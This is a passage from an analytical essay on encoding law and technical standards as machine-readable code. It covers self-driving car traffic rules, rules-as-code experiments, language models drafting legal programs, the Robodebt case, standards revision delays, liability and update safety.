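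In the first row the two braking distances cancel out, so the car needs only the 9 metres it covers while reacting. If the car in front could in fact brake at 10 m/s², a car following at 9 metres would hit it after about two seconds, travelling about 24 km/h faster. But an engineer cannot tell from the word "suddenly" whether to assume 8 or 10 m/s². A committee could set the number in a technical standard.

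The formula can also miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the car behind brakes at 10 m/s² and the one in front at 8, the formula gives a gap of minus 2 metres, although the cars would collide before stopping unless they started almost 2 metres apart. *SanDRA* avoids this by assuming that the car in front can always brake harder.

Exceptions require more choices. When another driver cuts in, the gap may suddenly be too small through no fault of the car behind. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) therefore suspend the distance rule for two seconds (ten time steps of 0.2 seconds) after a vehicle starts to cut in, so that the car behind can restore the gap. The wording of the German law does not specify this period.

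Encoding a rule can also turn a permission into a requirement. In China, drivers may turn right at a red light if they do not obstruct anyone with priority. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing driving software against Chinese traffic law, encodes this as a requirement to reach a certain speed when the way is clear. A cautious car that waited for the green light would fail the test, even though the law does not require it to turn on red.

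### When a car has to break a rule

If a broken-down vehicle blocks a narrow street and the only way past is across a solid line, a car that treats every rule as absolute will wait until someone moves the vehicle. Engineers could write an exception for this case, but Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every possible combination of conflicting rules. They instead use minimum-violation planning, in which the rules are ranked and the car chooses the path that violates the most important ones least.

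The table shows four invented options for passing the vehicle.

| Option | Collision | Delay | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No | Hours | None |
| Pass with a wide gap and return | No | 2 s | 6 s |
| Pass and stay in the wrong lane | No | 2 s | 30 s |
| Pass too closely | Yes | 2 s | 4 s |

Suppose the car's priorities are, in order, avoiding collisions, avoiding delay and staying behind the line. It rejects the last option because of the collision and the first because of the delay. The other two are equally fast, so it chooses the one that spends less time across the line. If staying behind the line ranked above avoiding delay, the car would wait.

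Halder and colleagues found a quick way to make such comparisons. They round each violation to a level and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule's level first. The option with the lowest number is best. With levels from 0 to 9, the four options might score 090, 012, 019 and 111, so the second is best. If the line ranked above the delay, the last two digits would swap, and waiting would be best with 009. The computer does this in binary, and ordinary software can search for the lowest number.

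In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this method took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a path. The usual method, which handles the rules one after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds and about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds. But the simulated car made a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so even the faster method would have been too slow for real traffic on the researchers' workstation. The researchers have not yet tested it in a real vehicle.

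The researchers also simulated a busy junction, where an ambulance approached from behind and an impatient driver cut in. The car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard for the driver. It could leave its lane because they had ranked making way for ambulances above lane-keeping.

The rest of their ranking of twelve rules is more debatable. Staying in lane comes sixth, giving way at junctions seventh and keeping to the schedule last. A car that followed this order strictly would wait behind the broken-down vehicle, and would fail to give way at a junction rather than leave its lane. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues give a shorter example, in which keeping clear of pedestrians outranks staying in lane, which in turn outranks the speed limit. A strict ranking ignores how large each violation is, so the car would exceed the limit by 40 km/h to avoid crossing the lane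 line by the smallest amount that counts as a violation.

### Checking the rules while driving

A planner like the one above uses the rules to choose a path. Software can also use them to veto another program's decisions, or to monitor a car and record its violations.

*SanDRA* describes software that can veto manoeuvres suggested by a language model. The model lists several in order of preference, such as slowing down and staying in lane. For each one, the software calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach while obeying the encoded rules and avoiding other vehicles. If there are none, it rejects the manoeuvre and checks the next. In one simulated approach to a junction with traffic lights, the software rejected every suggestion once it took the traffic rules into account, and the car braked to a stop.

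Stopping is usually the safest response when a car has no lawful option, but it can break a rule too. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu driverless taxi that caused long queues by stopping inside an intersection, and mentions a report that a Waymo taxi stopped illegally and obstructed emergency crews. A fallback that always stops the car therefore needs its own rules about where to stop.

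In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Jian and colleagues followed earlier work such as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) and built a monitor that compares a car's movements with driving requirements as it drives. They used a language model to derive the requirements from Chinese traffic law, then installed the monitor in the cars at a national competition for autonomous driving. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians.

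Of the 20 driving systems in the competition, 17 crossed lane markings illegally, for instance by changing lanes over a solid white line. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat an ambulance as an obstacle to avoid without representing its legal priority.

These figures do not show how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic, because the systems came from research institutions and the organisers designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations. Even so, experts confirmed that the monitor's results were accurate, and the experiment shows that a regulator could check compliance with specific rules without understanding how a car's software reaches its decisions. That would be particularly useful for end-to-end systems like Tesla's.

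A monitor also has to distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. If it flags every crossing of a solid line, it will flag a car that crosses one to pass a broken-down vehicle, and a company that wants a clean record might program its cars to wait instead. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that future systems will need more flexible ways to handle justified violations.

### Why traffic law resists encoding

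Some of these difficulties were known before any of these systems existed. Prakken (2017), in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, used Dutch traffic law to examine five features that make law hard to encode: exceptions, conflicts between rules, changes in the rules, open texture and the need for common sense. Open texture means that the boundaries of a legal term remain unsettled however carefully someone drafts it. For example, a law that is clear about people on foot may leave it uncertain whether a delivery robot using a crossing counts as a pedestrian.

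Researchers have made the most progress with the first three. Electronic traffic regulations directly address changing rules, and rankings can resolve conflicts, although someone still has to choose the order. Exceptions are difficult for ordinary logic because a conclusion, once proved, stays true whatever else one learns. Prakken considered whether "nonmonotonic" reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, could help. A program might conclude that a car must not enter a junction because the light is red, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that a police officer is waving the car through.

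Later researchers applied similar methods to real traffic rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes an earlier project that encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. The project's researchers simulated overtaking scenarios and asked experts to interpret them, to check that the program had correctly judged whether overtaking was safe.

Open texture and vagueness are harder to deal with. Some engineers argue that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts often decide cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, so a court could apply a much more exact rule. This is a good reason to give such cars exact rules, but it does not determine what those rules should be. For example, a recording can show that the gap was 12 metres at 108 km/h, but not whether the law required 9 metres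 or 20.

Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues are more optimistic in *No More Traffic Tickets*, writing that compliance with traffic rules "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break them. That may well be achievable for the encoded rules, but a court could still decide that a car programmed with the 9-metre gap had followed too closely, even if the car obeyed its formula on every journey. Garrett and colleagues note that courts may have to settle how traffic law applies when it depends on reasonableness or a driver's judgement. Encoding Britain's test of the careful and competent driver would raise the same problem.

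A regulator could reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbour, by promising to accept a particular value for the braking of the car in front. A single value would probably have to be conservative, because it would apply on both dry motorways and icy side streets, but the regulator could publish a separate value for each.

Common sense is a different problem because it concerns facts that a rule takes for granted. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* aims to keep evaluating the rules separate from gathering knowledge about the world. Programmers can then correct a rule without changing the software that recognises vehicles, but the rule still depends on that software's output. In the narrow street, the car may cross the solid line only if the vehicle ahead has broken down. If the software mistakes the last vehicle in a queue at a red light for a broken-down one, the car will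 pull into the oncoming lane to pass the whole queue, even if every rule is encoded correctly.

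## How accurately, and by whose authority, law is translated into code

People have also tried to encode laws other than traffic rules. In 1986 researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program, and several governments have since taken up "rules as code", the practice of publishing an executable version of a law beside its text. A New Zealand government team tried drafting rules and code together in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, which includes being simple enough for software to administer. In 2020 New South Wales published a machine-readable version of its new regulation on community gaming, which covers raffles and other small lotteries.

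Tax offices were encoding law long before the practice had a name. According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates what each person owes with a program written in the authority's own language, which dates from 1990. Researchers are rebuilding that program with modern tools so that they can check it. French researchers also created Catala, a language that places each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements.

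Premise 5 requires machines to interpret encoded requirements correctly. Statutes are a good place to test this, because researchers have measured how closely different encodings agree with one another and with decisions in real cases.

### One statute, several programs

In 2020 three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded the same parts of the country's Copyright Act. Each first defined basic statements, such as "the work is a literary work", and then connected these into if-then rules. On average, two coders shared only 4% of their statements and none of their rules. The following week they spent two hours agreeing on the main terms, then separately encoded other sections. This time they shared 58% of their statements but still only 1% of their rules.

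Many of the differences were harmless. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and both programs will give the same answers. After the researchers tidied up the names and formatting, the overlap in rules rose to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second. Other differences could have affected a real case. For example, the Act lists matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether copying for research is fair, and one of the three coders did not record them as obligations.

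*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) used these results as a baseline and tested a stricter method. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka learned a step-by-step procedure for defining statements and building rules. While the researchers monitored them, the two groups' rules were 87% the same, or 97% when rules that differed only in form were counted as the same. When the groups encoded other sections without monitoring, these figures fell to 18% and 38%. Training evidently helps, but the same people supervised both groups, so the students may have learned to make the same choices whether or not those choices were right.

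Lawyers and programmers also approach the task differently. *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, cites flawed legal software that ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people. The Berkman Klein Center's 2024 summary of the research, also titled *Code-ifying the Law*, attributes errors, misunderstandings and distortions of policy to the divide between the two disciplines.

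Having lawyers review the code is an obvious safeguard, but they can miss mistakes. *Catala* (2021) describes an informal test in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then read Catala code for part of US tax law, which they did not know. The researchers had planted a mistake in the code. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of them had missed the mistake. The researchers found the result encouraging after so little training.

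### First drafts by language models

A proficient coder reportedly translates four or five pages of law a day, so the French tax code would take one person about three and a half years. Language models can produce a draft in minutes, and several recent experiments have tested the quality of their drafts.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived the rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. The researchers checked the translations by hand and found 12 correct when the model worked from ordinary English and 11 when it worked from a simplified, more regular English. The best method, which had the model describe the road scene before writing any code, produced 15 correct translations. The description brought out facts that the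 rules leave unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.

None of the three methods could handle a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. The model also turned "safe distance" into a label with no numerical value, and it tended to translate rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions.

The Dutch government has a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for instance to put up a wind turbine. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares the expert-written decision models behind the site with versions generated by GPT-5.1. For each of 95 models, GPT-5.1 received the legal text and, in some runs, a list of the questions the decision model should include and the answers it could give. Graus could run 58 of the generated models on every possible combination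 of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, they gave the same answer as the official model 51% to 53% of the time.

For models that only answer whether an application is complete, agreement was about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, but results varied widely. When only the best of five attempts was counted, a third of the generated models matched the official one on every input, and half matched it on at least 90% of inputs. Someone without the official model, however, would not know which attempt to trust. A similar structure does not guarantee the same answers either. A generated model for wind turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official one but gave the same answer only 30% of the time.

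Graus had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and newer models would probably do better. The test was also harsh in that it gave unlikely combinations of inputs the same weight as common ones.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes in detail the mistakes ChatGPT-5 made when encoding Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but gives no accuracy score. Article 6 lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. One ground is consent, which a person must give freely. If a company offers a service only to people who consent to a use of data that the service does not need, the law treats this as one factor in deciding whether they consented freely. Under the model's rule, such consent would never count as freely given. Another ground allows a company to use a person's data before signing a contract, if that person has asked it to take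 some preparatory step. The model left out the request in one of its rules. Both rules would look plausible to a programmer who had not read the article closely.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

Most experiments of this kind grade a program against an answer key written by someone who has read the same law. Suppose a benefits law contains an exception that changes the result in 10 of 100 test cases. If the person writing the key overlooks the exception, the key is wrong in those 10 cases. A program that also overlooks it will score 100%, while one that applies the law correctly will score 90%.

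In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used a language model to translate data-breach laws from 13 US states into Python code, which passed 89.4% of their tests. The tests compared the code with the researchers' own annotations of the same paragraphs, so the result measures how well the model reproduced their reading of the law, not how often that reading was wrong.

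Even expert graders may disagree about what a legal term means. In the GDPR experiment, the lawyers criticised the model for limiting "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, because they thought the term could include private property. But the GDPR's recitals explain the term by reference to life and physical integrity, so other lawyers might well agree with the model.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) avoids this problem by using records of real cases. South Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and listed firms state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program from the law and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements, which 1,677 firms made for the financial years 2015 to 2023.

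In 2015, the law replaced a test based on staff numbers and capital with one based on revenue. A transitional provision allowed firms that had qualified under the old test to keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is not in the main text of the law, where a programmer would look first. The table shows how often the program agreed with the firms as Bae added provisions to it.

| Provisions in the program | 2015 to 2017 | All years | Firms within 20% of the revenue limit, all years |
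|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue limits and a grace period for firms that outgrow them | 83–86% | 87.8% | 73.5% |
| The same, plus the transitional provision | 89–90% | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, plus a limit of one grace period per firm | 89–90% | 89.1% | 76.8% |

Classifying every firm as qualifying would have matched 66% of the statements, so the program's 89% agreement is a real achievement but less impressive than it seems. Among firms close to the revenue limit, where people most need its answer, the program disagreed with almost one statement in four. Some of these disagreements did not come from misreading the law. In a sample of 60, about a third seemed to come from a requirement that firms be independent of larger groups, which the program omits, and about a quarter from grace periods that firms had used before the data begin.

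Bae then had language models write the program and graded the results against both Bae's own program and the firms' statements. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the relevant provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases but with the firms' statements in only 89.0%. Without any legal text, the figures were 93.9% and 86.6%. Supplying the provisions therefore seemed to improve accuracy by 5.0 percentage points when measured against Bae's program, but by only 2.4 against the firms' statements. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because wherever Bae's program is wrong, a program that agrees with it is also wrong. Still, a researcher who graded only against Bae's program would have overestimated both the accuracy of the models' programs and the benefit of supplying the right provisions.

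Independent records have their own errors. A firm may misunderstand the law, or copy last year's sentence without checking it. An audit also found mistakes in how Bae's software had read the annual reports, and correcting them changed one of the study's conclusions. Few areas of law have such records, and none can exist for a rule that nobody has applied yet, such as a new requirement for driverless cars.

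### Whoever writes the code chooses a reading

That conclusion concerned an ambiguous sentence in the transitional provision. Firms that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for three more years. The sentence denies this grace period to firms that benefit from the transition, but it is unclear whether they lose it only during the transition or permanently. A lawyer can advise a client that both readings are arguable, but a program has to return yes or no. Bae, who has no legal training, chose the stricter reading, a choice that affects 78 firms in the data.

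After the corrections, the firms' statements supported that reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered, and a practising lawyer also preferred it. But Bae notes that only a court could decide the question, and found no court or ministry that had done so. The choice of reading can affect more than a firm's tax benefits. Bae cites work by Coppola in which applying competing readings of Italy's electoral law to data from the 2022 election changed who won seats in parliament.

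A coder who settles a question of legal interpretation does part of a judge's job without a judge's authority. Australian courts, for instance, rule only on actual disputes, so nobody can ask them to approve an encoding in advance. Officials have always had to interpret laws in manuals and forms before applying them. Publishing code forces them to make their interpretations explicit and lets outsiders test the code on thousands of cases. But an official who follows a manual can notice that a case is unusual and ask for advice, whereas a program simply applies its author's interpretation.

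How serious this is depends on whether the code or the text prevails when they conflict. A court can declare the code wrong if the text prevails, but can do little more than check that the program ran properly if the code does. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers making the algorithm the law, which would avoid any loss in translation, but objects that only programmers and engineers could then consult it.

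Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher, has a deeper objection that applies even to code without mistakes. Somebody has to apply written law after the event, so people can argue that a rule does not fit their situation or that its words can be read differently. Code that applies itself removes that opportunity, because its author fixed the meaning before the situation arose. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) similarly warns that people may become less able to use legal remedies even though they keep the right to go to court. Someone whose payment a computer has stopped must discover that a rule in the program caused it, and find out what the rule was, before they can argue about it.

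### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a mistaken legal assumption on a large scale. Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered the whole year. The system divided each person's annual income by 26, compared the result with what they had reported, and sent demands for repayment when the figures did not match.

Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights they received benefits.

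The law did not allow the government to establish debts in this way. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Royal Commission on the scheme as evidence of the harm automated decisions can do without adequate legal control.

More accurate programming would not have prevented this, because the software did the division correctly. Tests that officials based on the same assumption would also have passed. Checking the results against independent evidence, such as a few hundred people's payslips, would have exposed the fault quickly. Human officials also make mistakes, but rarely all the same one, and some would probably have noticed that a claimant had been out of work.

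As with an encoded standard, one correction can at least fix a common mistake everywhere. If every car in a fleet misreads the same parking rule, the company can update all the cars in a day and use its records to find the earlier violations. This is a reasonable defence of automation for parking fines, which a city can refund, but a much weaker one for a rule about giving way to pedestrians, where a mistake may cause an injury that can't be undone.

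### Three answers to the objections

Governments can choose not to give code legal force. Under rules as code, the text usually remains the law and the code is a tool for understanding it, so courts still decide what the law means. This protection is incomplete because many people will treat the official program as correct, just as solicitors in England and Wales treated optional examples as rules. A self-driving car that follows an encoded rule also acts on it immediately, whatever the code's legal status.

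New Zealand's experiment suggests another approach, writing the text and the code together. If the Korean drafters had needed to encode their transitional provision, they would have had to decide how long it excluded the grace period, and could have put that decision into the text. The people with authority to make the choice would then have made it. Joint drafting cannot help with laws already in force, or with situations the drafters did not foresee. And if few members of a parliament can read the code that accompanies a text, their vote on the text does not meaningfully approve the code.

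Finally, the law can give anyone affected by an encoded rule the right to have a human decide their case from the legal text. This answers much of Hildebrandt's objection in areas such as tax and benefits, provided the authority explains which rule it applied and suspends the consequences during the review. Robodebt shows why suspension matters, since people without savings had to dispute debts that the government was already trying to collect.

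The objection also applies more to some uses of code than to others. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver places the technologies on a spectrum of impact, starting with labels that mark the structure of a legal document. Such labels leave everyone free to read the text for themselves. A program that checks a new law for contradictions before parliament votes on it does not reduce the courts' authority either.

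### Which provisions translate well

The official Dutch rule on notifying the authorities about a wind turbine is easy to encode because each condition has a yes-or-no answer that somebody can check. The duty applies if the turbine generates electricity and has a rotor more than two metres across, unless it stands in the North Sea or belongs to a wind farm of three or more. Provisions are harder to encode when they refer to other laws, give an open-ended list of examples or depend on a judgement about the facts. In Graus's experiment, the generated models for determining which duties apply resembled the official ones much less when the legal text had long sentences or many cross-references.

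The type of provision is a more reliable guide to whether a law can be encoded than the law's subject. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines among the areas suitable for encoding, and constitutional interpretation among the unsuitable ones. But data protection law contains both definite requirements and terms like "freely given", which the ChatGPT-5 experiment showed are easy to distort. German hospital law is also mixed. A program can check whether a hospital has performed the minimum number of certain operations normally required each year to be allowed to continue performing them. But health insurers may refuse a hospital only if they have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast, which a program cannot check. Over the four years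 that Bae studied, the proportion of hospitals below the minimum that were entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%.

In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated how much of a policy can be turned into tests. They used language models to extract individual rules from four documents and to judge whether each rule had an objective pass or fail condition.

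| Document | Rules extracted | Judged testable |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule, on US medical records | 77 | 85.7% |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | 117 | 43.6% |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% |

The part of the AI Act that they used contains the main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. An inspector could not check any of its testable rules from a system's inputs and outputs alone, and would need other evidence, such as logs or documents. The low score is to be expected because the Act leaves the detail to standards, and it means that encoding the Act itself would achieve little until those standards exist.

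*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that, even when a norm is open, software could check whether an argument addresses every factor the law requires, in the right order and with valid steps between them. For instance, software could confirm that a decision on fair copying had dealt with each matter in the Australian list, but not that the decision-maker had weighed them sensibly.

Technical standards should be easier to encode than most statutes, because committees already write many of the requirements as measurements. Authority is also less of a problem, because a committee that finds an ambiguity while encoding its own clause can amend the clause. Courts would still have the final say on what a harmonised standard means, so even the committee's own encoding could be legally wrong.

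The newest version of a rule is not always the one that applies, so a machine might be wrong to adopt a revision at once even when it could do so safely. The Korean program wrongly applied the 2015 test to firms that the transitional provision still protected. US tax authorities publish each year's income tax amounts the previous autumn, so software that always used the latest document would calculate this year's tax with next year's figures. Bae found that using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of 2,000 test returns. Product rules have similar transitions, such as the AI Act's exemption for models already on sale. Electronic traffic regulations include the date each rule takes effect, but an encoded product standard would also have to identify the older products to which the previous version still applies.

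## Goals and machine-interpretable standards used together

The pacing gap could remain even if all five premises are true. Under premise 4, standards committees can revise detail faster than legislators, but to close the gap they would have to keep up with the technology. If a committee takes one year to revise a clause that would take a parliament five, a company that updates its software every month will still have released twelve versions during that year. Under premise 5, a revision reaches the machine quickly once it exists, but this does not help anyone notice sooner that a revision is needed.

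The two parts of the proposal are also in tension. A goal can apply to new situations because its terms are open-ended, but software can apply a rule mechanically only if someone has defined its terms precisely. Suppose the law requires a self-driving car to leave enough room when passing a cyclist, and a standard encodes this as 1.5 metres. The goal covers a wobbling child, a wide cargo bike and a bridge in high wind, but the 1.5-metre rule doesn't account for any of them. Encoding the goal therefore brings back the fixed detail that legislators had left out.

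The effect of combining a goal with a number depends on which prevails when they conflict. If the goal prevails, a car can keep 1.5 metres away from a cyclist and still break the law, so its maker cannot rely on the encoded rule. If the number prevails, the goal has no effect wherever a number exists, and the law stops adapting. The EU's presumption of conformity is a compromise in which following the standard counts as compliance until an authority shows otherwise. This works when people have months to argue about a product, but a car approaching a cyclist has about a second to recognise an exceptional case. Engineers can program exceptions in advance, but each one is another closed term.

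Treating the number as a minimum helps because other software can then leave more room for the child. But more room is not always safer, since extra room for a cyclist can mean less room for oncoming traffic.

### Whether fast revision makes fixed detail harmless

Defenders of the proposal can reply that fixed detail does little harm if a committee can correct it quickly. Suppose changes on the road make the cyclist clause wrong once every 36 months. The clause is then wrong two-thirds of the time if each correction takes 24 months, but only one-sixth of the time if it takes six. But if the technology makes a clause wrong every three months, a committee that needs six months will issue corrections that are already out of date.

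The reply is therefore good for details that change slowly. It is weaker where people could be injured because of a wrong number before anyone corrects it. Each revision also creates work for everyone who has to test the result.

### One clause from the committee to the car

Suppose heavy cargo bikes become common, and near misses suggest that 1.5 metres is too little. The table shows how the revised clause reaches the car. The times are invented.

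| Step | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and authorities notice the problem | 6 | Better reporting of near misses |
| The committee agrees on 2 metres | 18 | A less demanding consensus procedure |
| The revision gains legal effect | 3 | Legal review of earlier drafts |
| The standards body issues it, and companies put it into their software | 1 | A signed, encoded release |
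| Manufacturers test the new behaviour and update their safety cases | 3 | Testing a range of distances in advance |
| The authority approves the change | 2 | Approving that range in advance |
| The cars install it | 1 | Automatic installation |

The whole process takes 34 months, and encoding and automatic installation together remove at most two of them.

The tests are necessary because a new number can change how the car drives. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is passing a cyclist in a lane 4.6 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb. That leaves 1.6 metres, so the car can keep a 1.5-metre gap without leaving its lane. To keep a 2-metre gap, it has to cross the centre line by 40 centimetres or wait behind the cyclist. A revision meant to protect cyclists could therefore cause head-on collisions, and the old safety case may not show that the car can avoid them in this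 situation.

A manufacturer could do much of this work beforehand. The EU AI Act already lets a manufacturer include planned changes in its original assessment. A carmaker could similarly test every gap from 1 to 2.5 metres before the first sale and ask the authority to approve the whole range. Legal review can also start earlier. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission assesses draft AI standards before the public comment stage. If these measures cut the review to one month and made the last four steps almost immediate, the process would still take about 25 months, because people would spend 24 months noticing the problem and agreeing on an answer.

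Advance approval works only for foreseeable changes, such as a different number. If the committee instead required cars to recognise cargo bikes as a separate kind of vehicle, manufacturers might need new software and new evidence.

Another delay can occur when a statute is amended. Blycha and colleagues point out that an official register's data service shows an amendment only after the register publishes the amended text, which may be after the amendment takes effect. Even a machine that checks the register every day could therefore apply the old law. Most registers also send no machine-readable notice of changes. Blycha and colleagues want legal records to include both the date on which a provision applied to an action and the version the machine used. A court could then find the cause of a mistake, but only after the mistake had happened.

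### Adopting future versions automatically

A law can refer to a standard in two ways. A static reference names a particular edition, such as the 2026 edition. A dynamic reference covers the standard as its committee amends it, so a new edition gains legal force without a further decision. A dynamic reference would remove the three months in the table, but it would also let a private committee change the law.

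US federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition of a standard into a regulation, and must amend the regulation to adopt a later one. Harmonised standards in the EU work similarly, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it. Courts may also object to private lawmaking. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed large coal producers and a majority of miners to set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. A committee of carmakers whose decisions automatically bound competitors could face a similar challenge.

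Contracts often use dynamic references. For example, a promise to comply with "all applicable laws" normally includes future laws. The companies that sign such a contract have agreed to this, but people affected by a standard may never have had a say.

Legislators could limit the delegation by letting the committee choose any distance between 1 and 2.5 metres and reserving for themselves the decision to go outside that range. They could also let a revision take effect after 60 days unless a public authority objects, much as UN vehicle regulations enter into force unless too many governments object. An authority without enough experts might object to almost nothing, so the limits on distance are the more dependable safeguard.

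### Who pays when the encoded rule is wrong

Suppose the committee agrees on 2 metres, an editor types 0.2, and a car that obeys the file hits a cyclist. The cyclist might blame the editor, the standards body that signed the file or the manufacturer whose car accepted an absurd value. If the file was correct but reached the car late, the company that distributed it might be responsible instead.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid an accident. The recorded speed could be the same in both cases, so a court would need other records to tell them apart. Constant, Westermann and colleagues (*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, 2024) argue that a manufacturer defending itself in court would have to explain each step of its system's legal reasoning. This is much easier with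 an encoded rule than with a neural network.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. A carmaker could use this defence if the law required its car to keep the encoded distance, but probably not if the company had chosen to follow a voluntary standard. Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

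The defence also affects how companies design cars. If following the code always protected a manufacturer, it would have less reason to make its car leave extra room for a wobbling child. But manufacturers would check every release themselves if following the code never helped their defence, losing much of the time that encoding saves. A court could reasonably count compliance in the manufacturer's favour unless the car had information that made the danger obvious.

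The cyclist should not have to find out who made the mistake before getting compensation. One solution is to let the cyclist claim from the manufacturer, which could then recover the money from whoever caused the error. Standards bodies might refuse to publish encoded rules on those terms, or charge much more for them, because one mistyped number could lead to thousands of claims.

### Updates that reach every car

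A digital signature helps a car reject a forged rule, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key, but it does not show that a genuine rule is correct. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a genuine but faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A signed file containing the 0.2-metre mistake could likewise reach every car that trusts the standards body.

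Software companies often limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of devices first. This is harder with law because a new rule normally binds everyone from the same day. If only one car in a hundred had the 2-metre rule on that day, the other 99 could be breaking the law. The standards body should publish the rule several weeks before it takes effect. Cars could install it in stages and calculate how they would drive under it, without yet acting on the result. Engineers would soon notice if thousands of cars were planning to pass cyclists at 20 centimetres. For most revisions, delivering the rule before it takes effect makes the system safer.

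Blycha and colleagues suggest another safeguard, requiring several separately run systems to approve the most serious actions. They compare it with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could not mobilise fifty or more armoured troops until his half of the tally matched the ruler's, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. Similarly, a new driving rule could require signatures from both a standards body and a vehicle authority. Both might still overlook the typing mistake, and an attacker would probably try to use the emergency exception.

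Withdrawing a bad rule is also difficult if a car is offline. If the car's permission to use a rule lasts 24 hours, it could follow the bad rule for up to a day after the authority withdraws it. But if the permission lasts ten minutes, a car without a signal would soon have to stop or fall back on another rule.

### Letting the machine read the goal

Language models might avoid the conflict between open-ended goals and code that needs exact values. If a model could read "leave enough room" and apply it to the cyclist ahead, nobody would have to choose a distance in advance.

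Constant and colleagues sketched an early version of this idea. A manufacturer selling the same car in France, Australia and the United States would need a great deal of work to program each country's law by hand, so they wanted the car to load and apply the legal text itself. Their method combined a language model with a structured path of legal questions and a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities. They illustrated it with a section of the California Vehicle Code that the car would use to decide whether to start its engine. This was a proof of principle and did not test how such a car would behave in traffic.

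In the more recent Dutch and Korean experiments, the programs that language models wrote from legal text did not always match the official models or companies' own statements. A language model that applied the law directly would avoid programming mistakes, but it could still misread the text, and there would be no program to check beforehand.

Two 2026 studies from Flinders University in Australia tested models that answer questions directly. As Blycha and colleagues describe, the researchers placed a layer of ordinary software around the models that controlled which official sources they could rely on, required citations, and declined risky questions or sent them to a person. In one study, the layer improved all four models across about 12,600 scored answers. In the other, it narrowed the range of refusal rates among ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. A fairly small model inside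 the layer was more accurate about when to refuse than any leading model without it.

These improvements are substantial, but they came from fixed rules outside the models, so they are stronger evidence for combining models with closed code than for letting models interpret goals freely. The first study's recommendations cover single answers to questions and exclude agents that take actions. In the second study, language models wrote and checked the questions, and the researchers did not test what happened when a policy changed, which is when a system would need to reinterpret the law.

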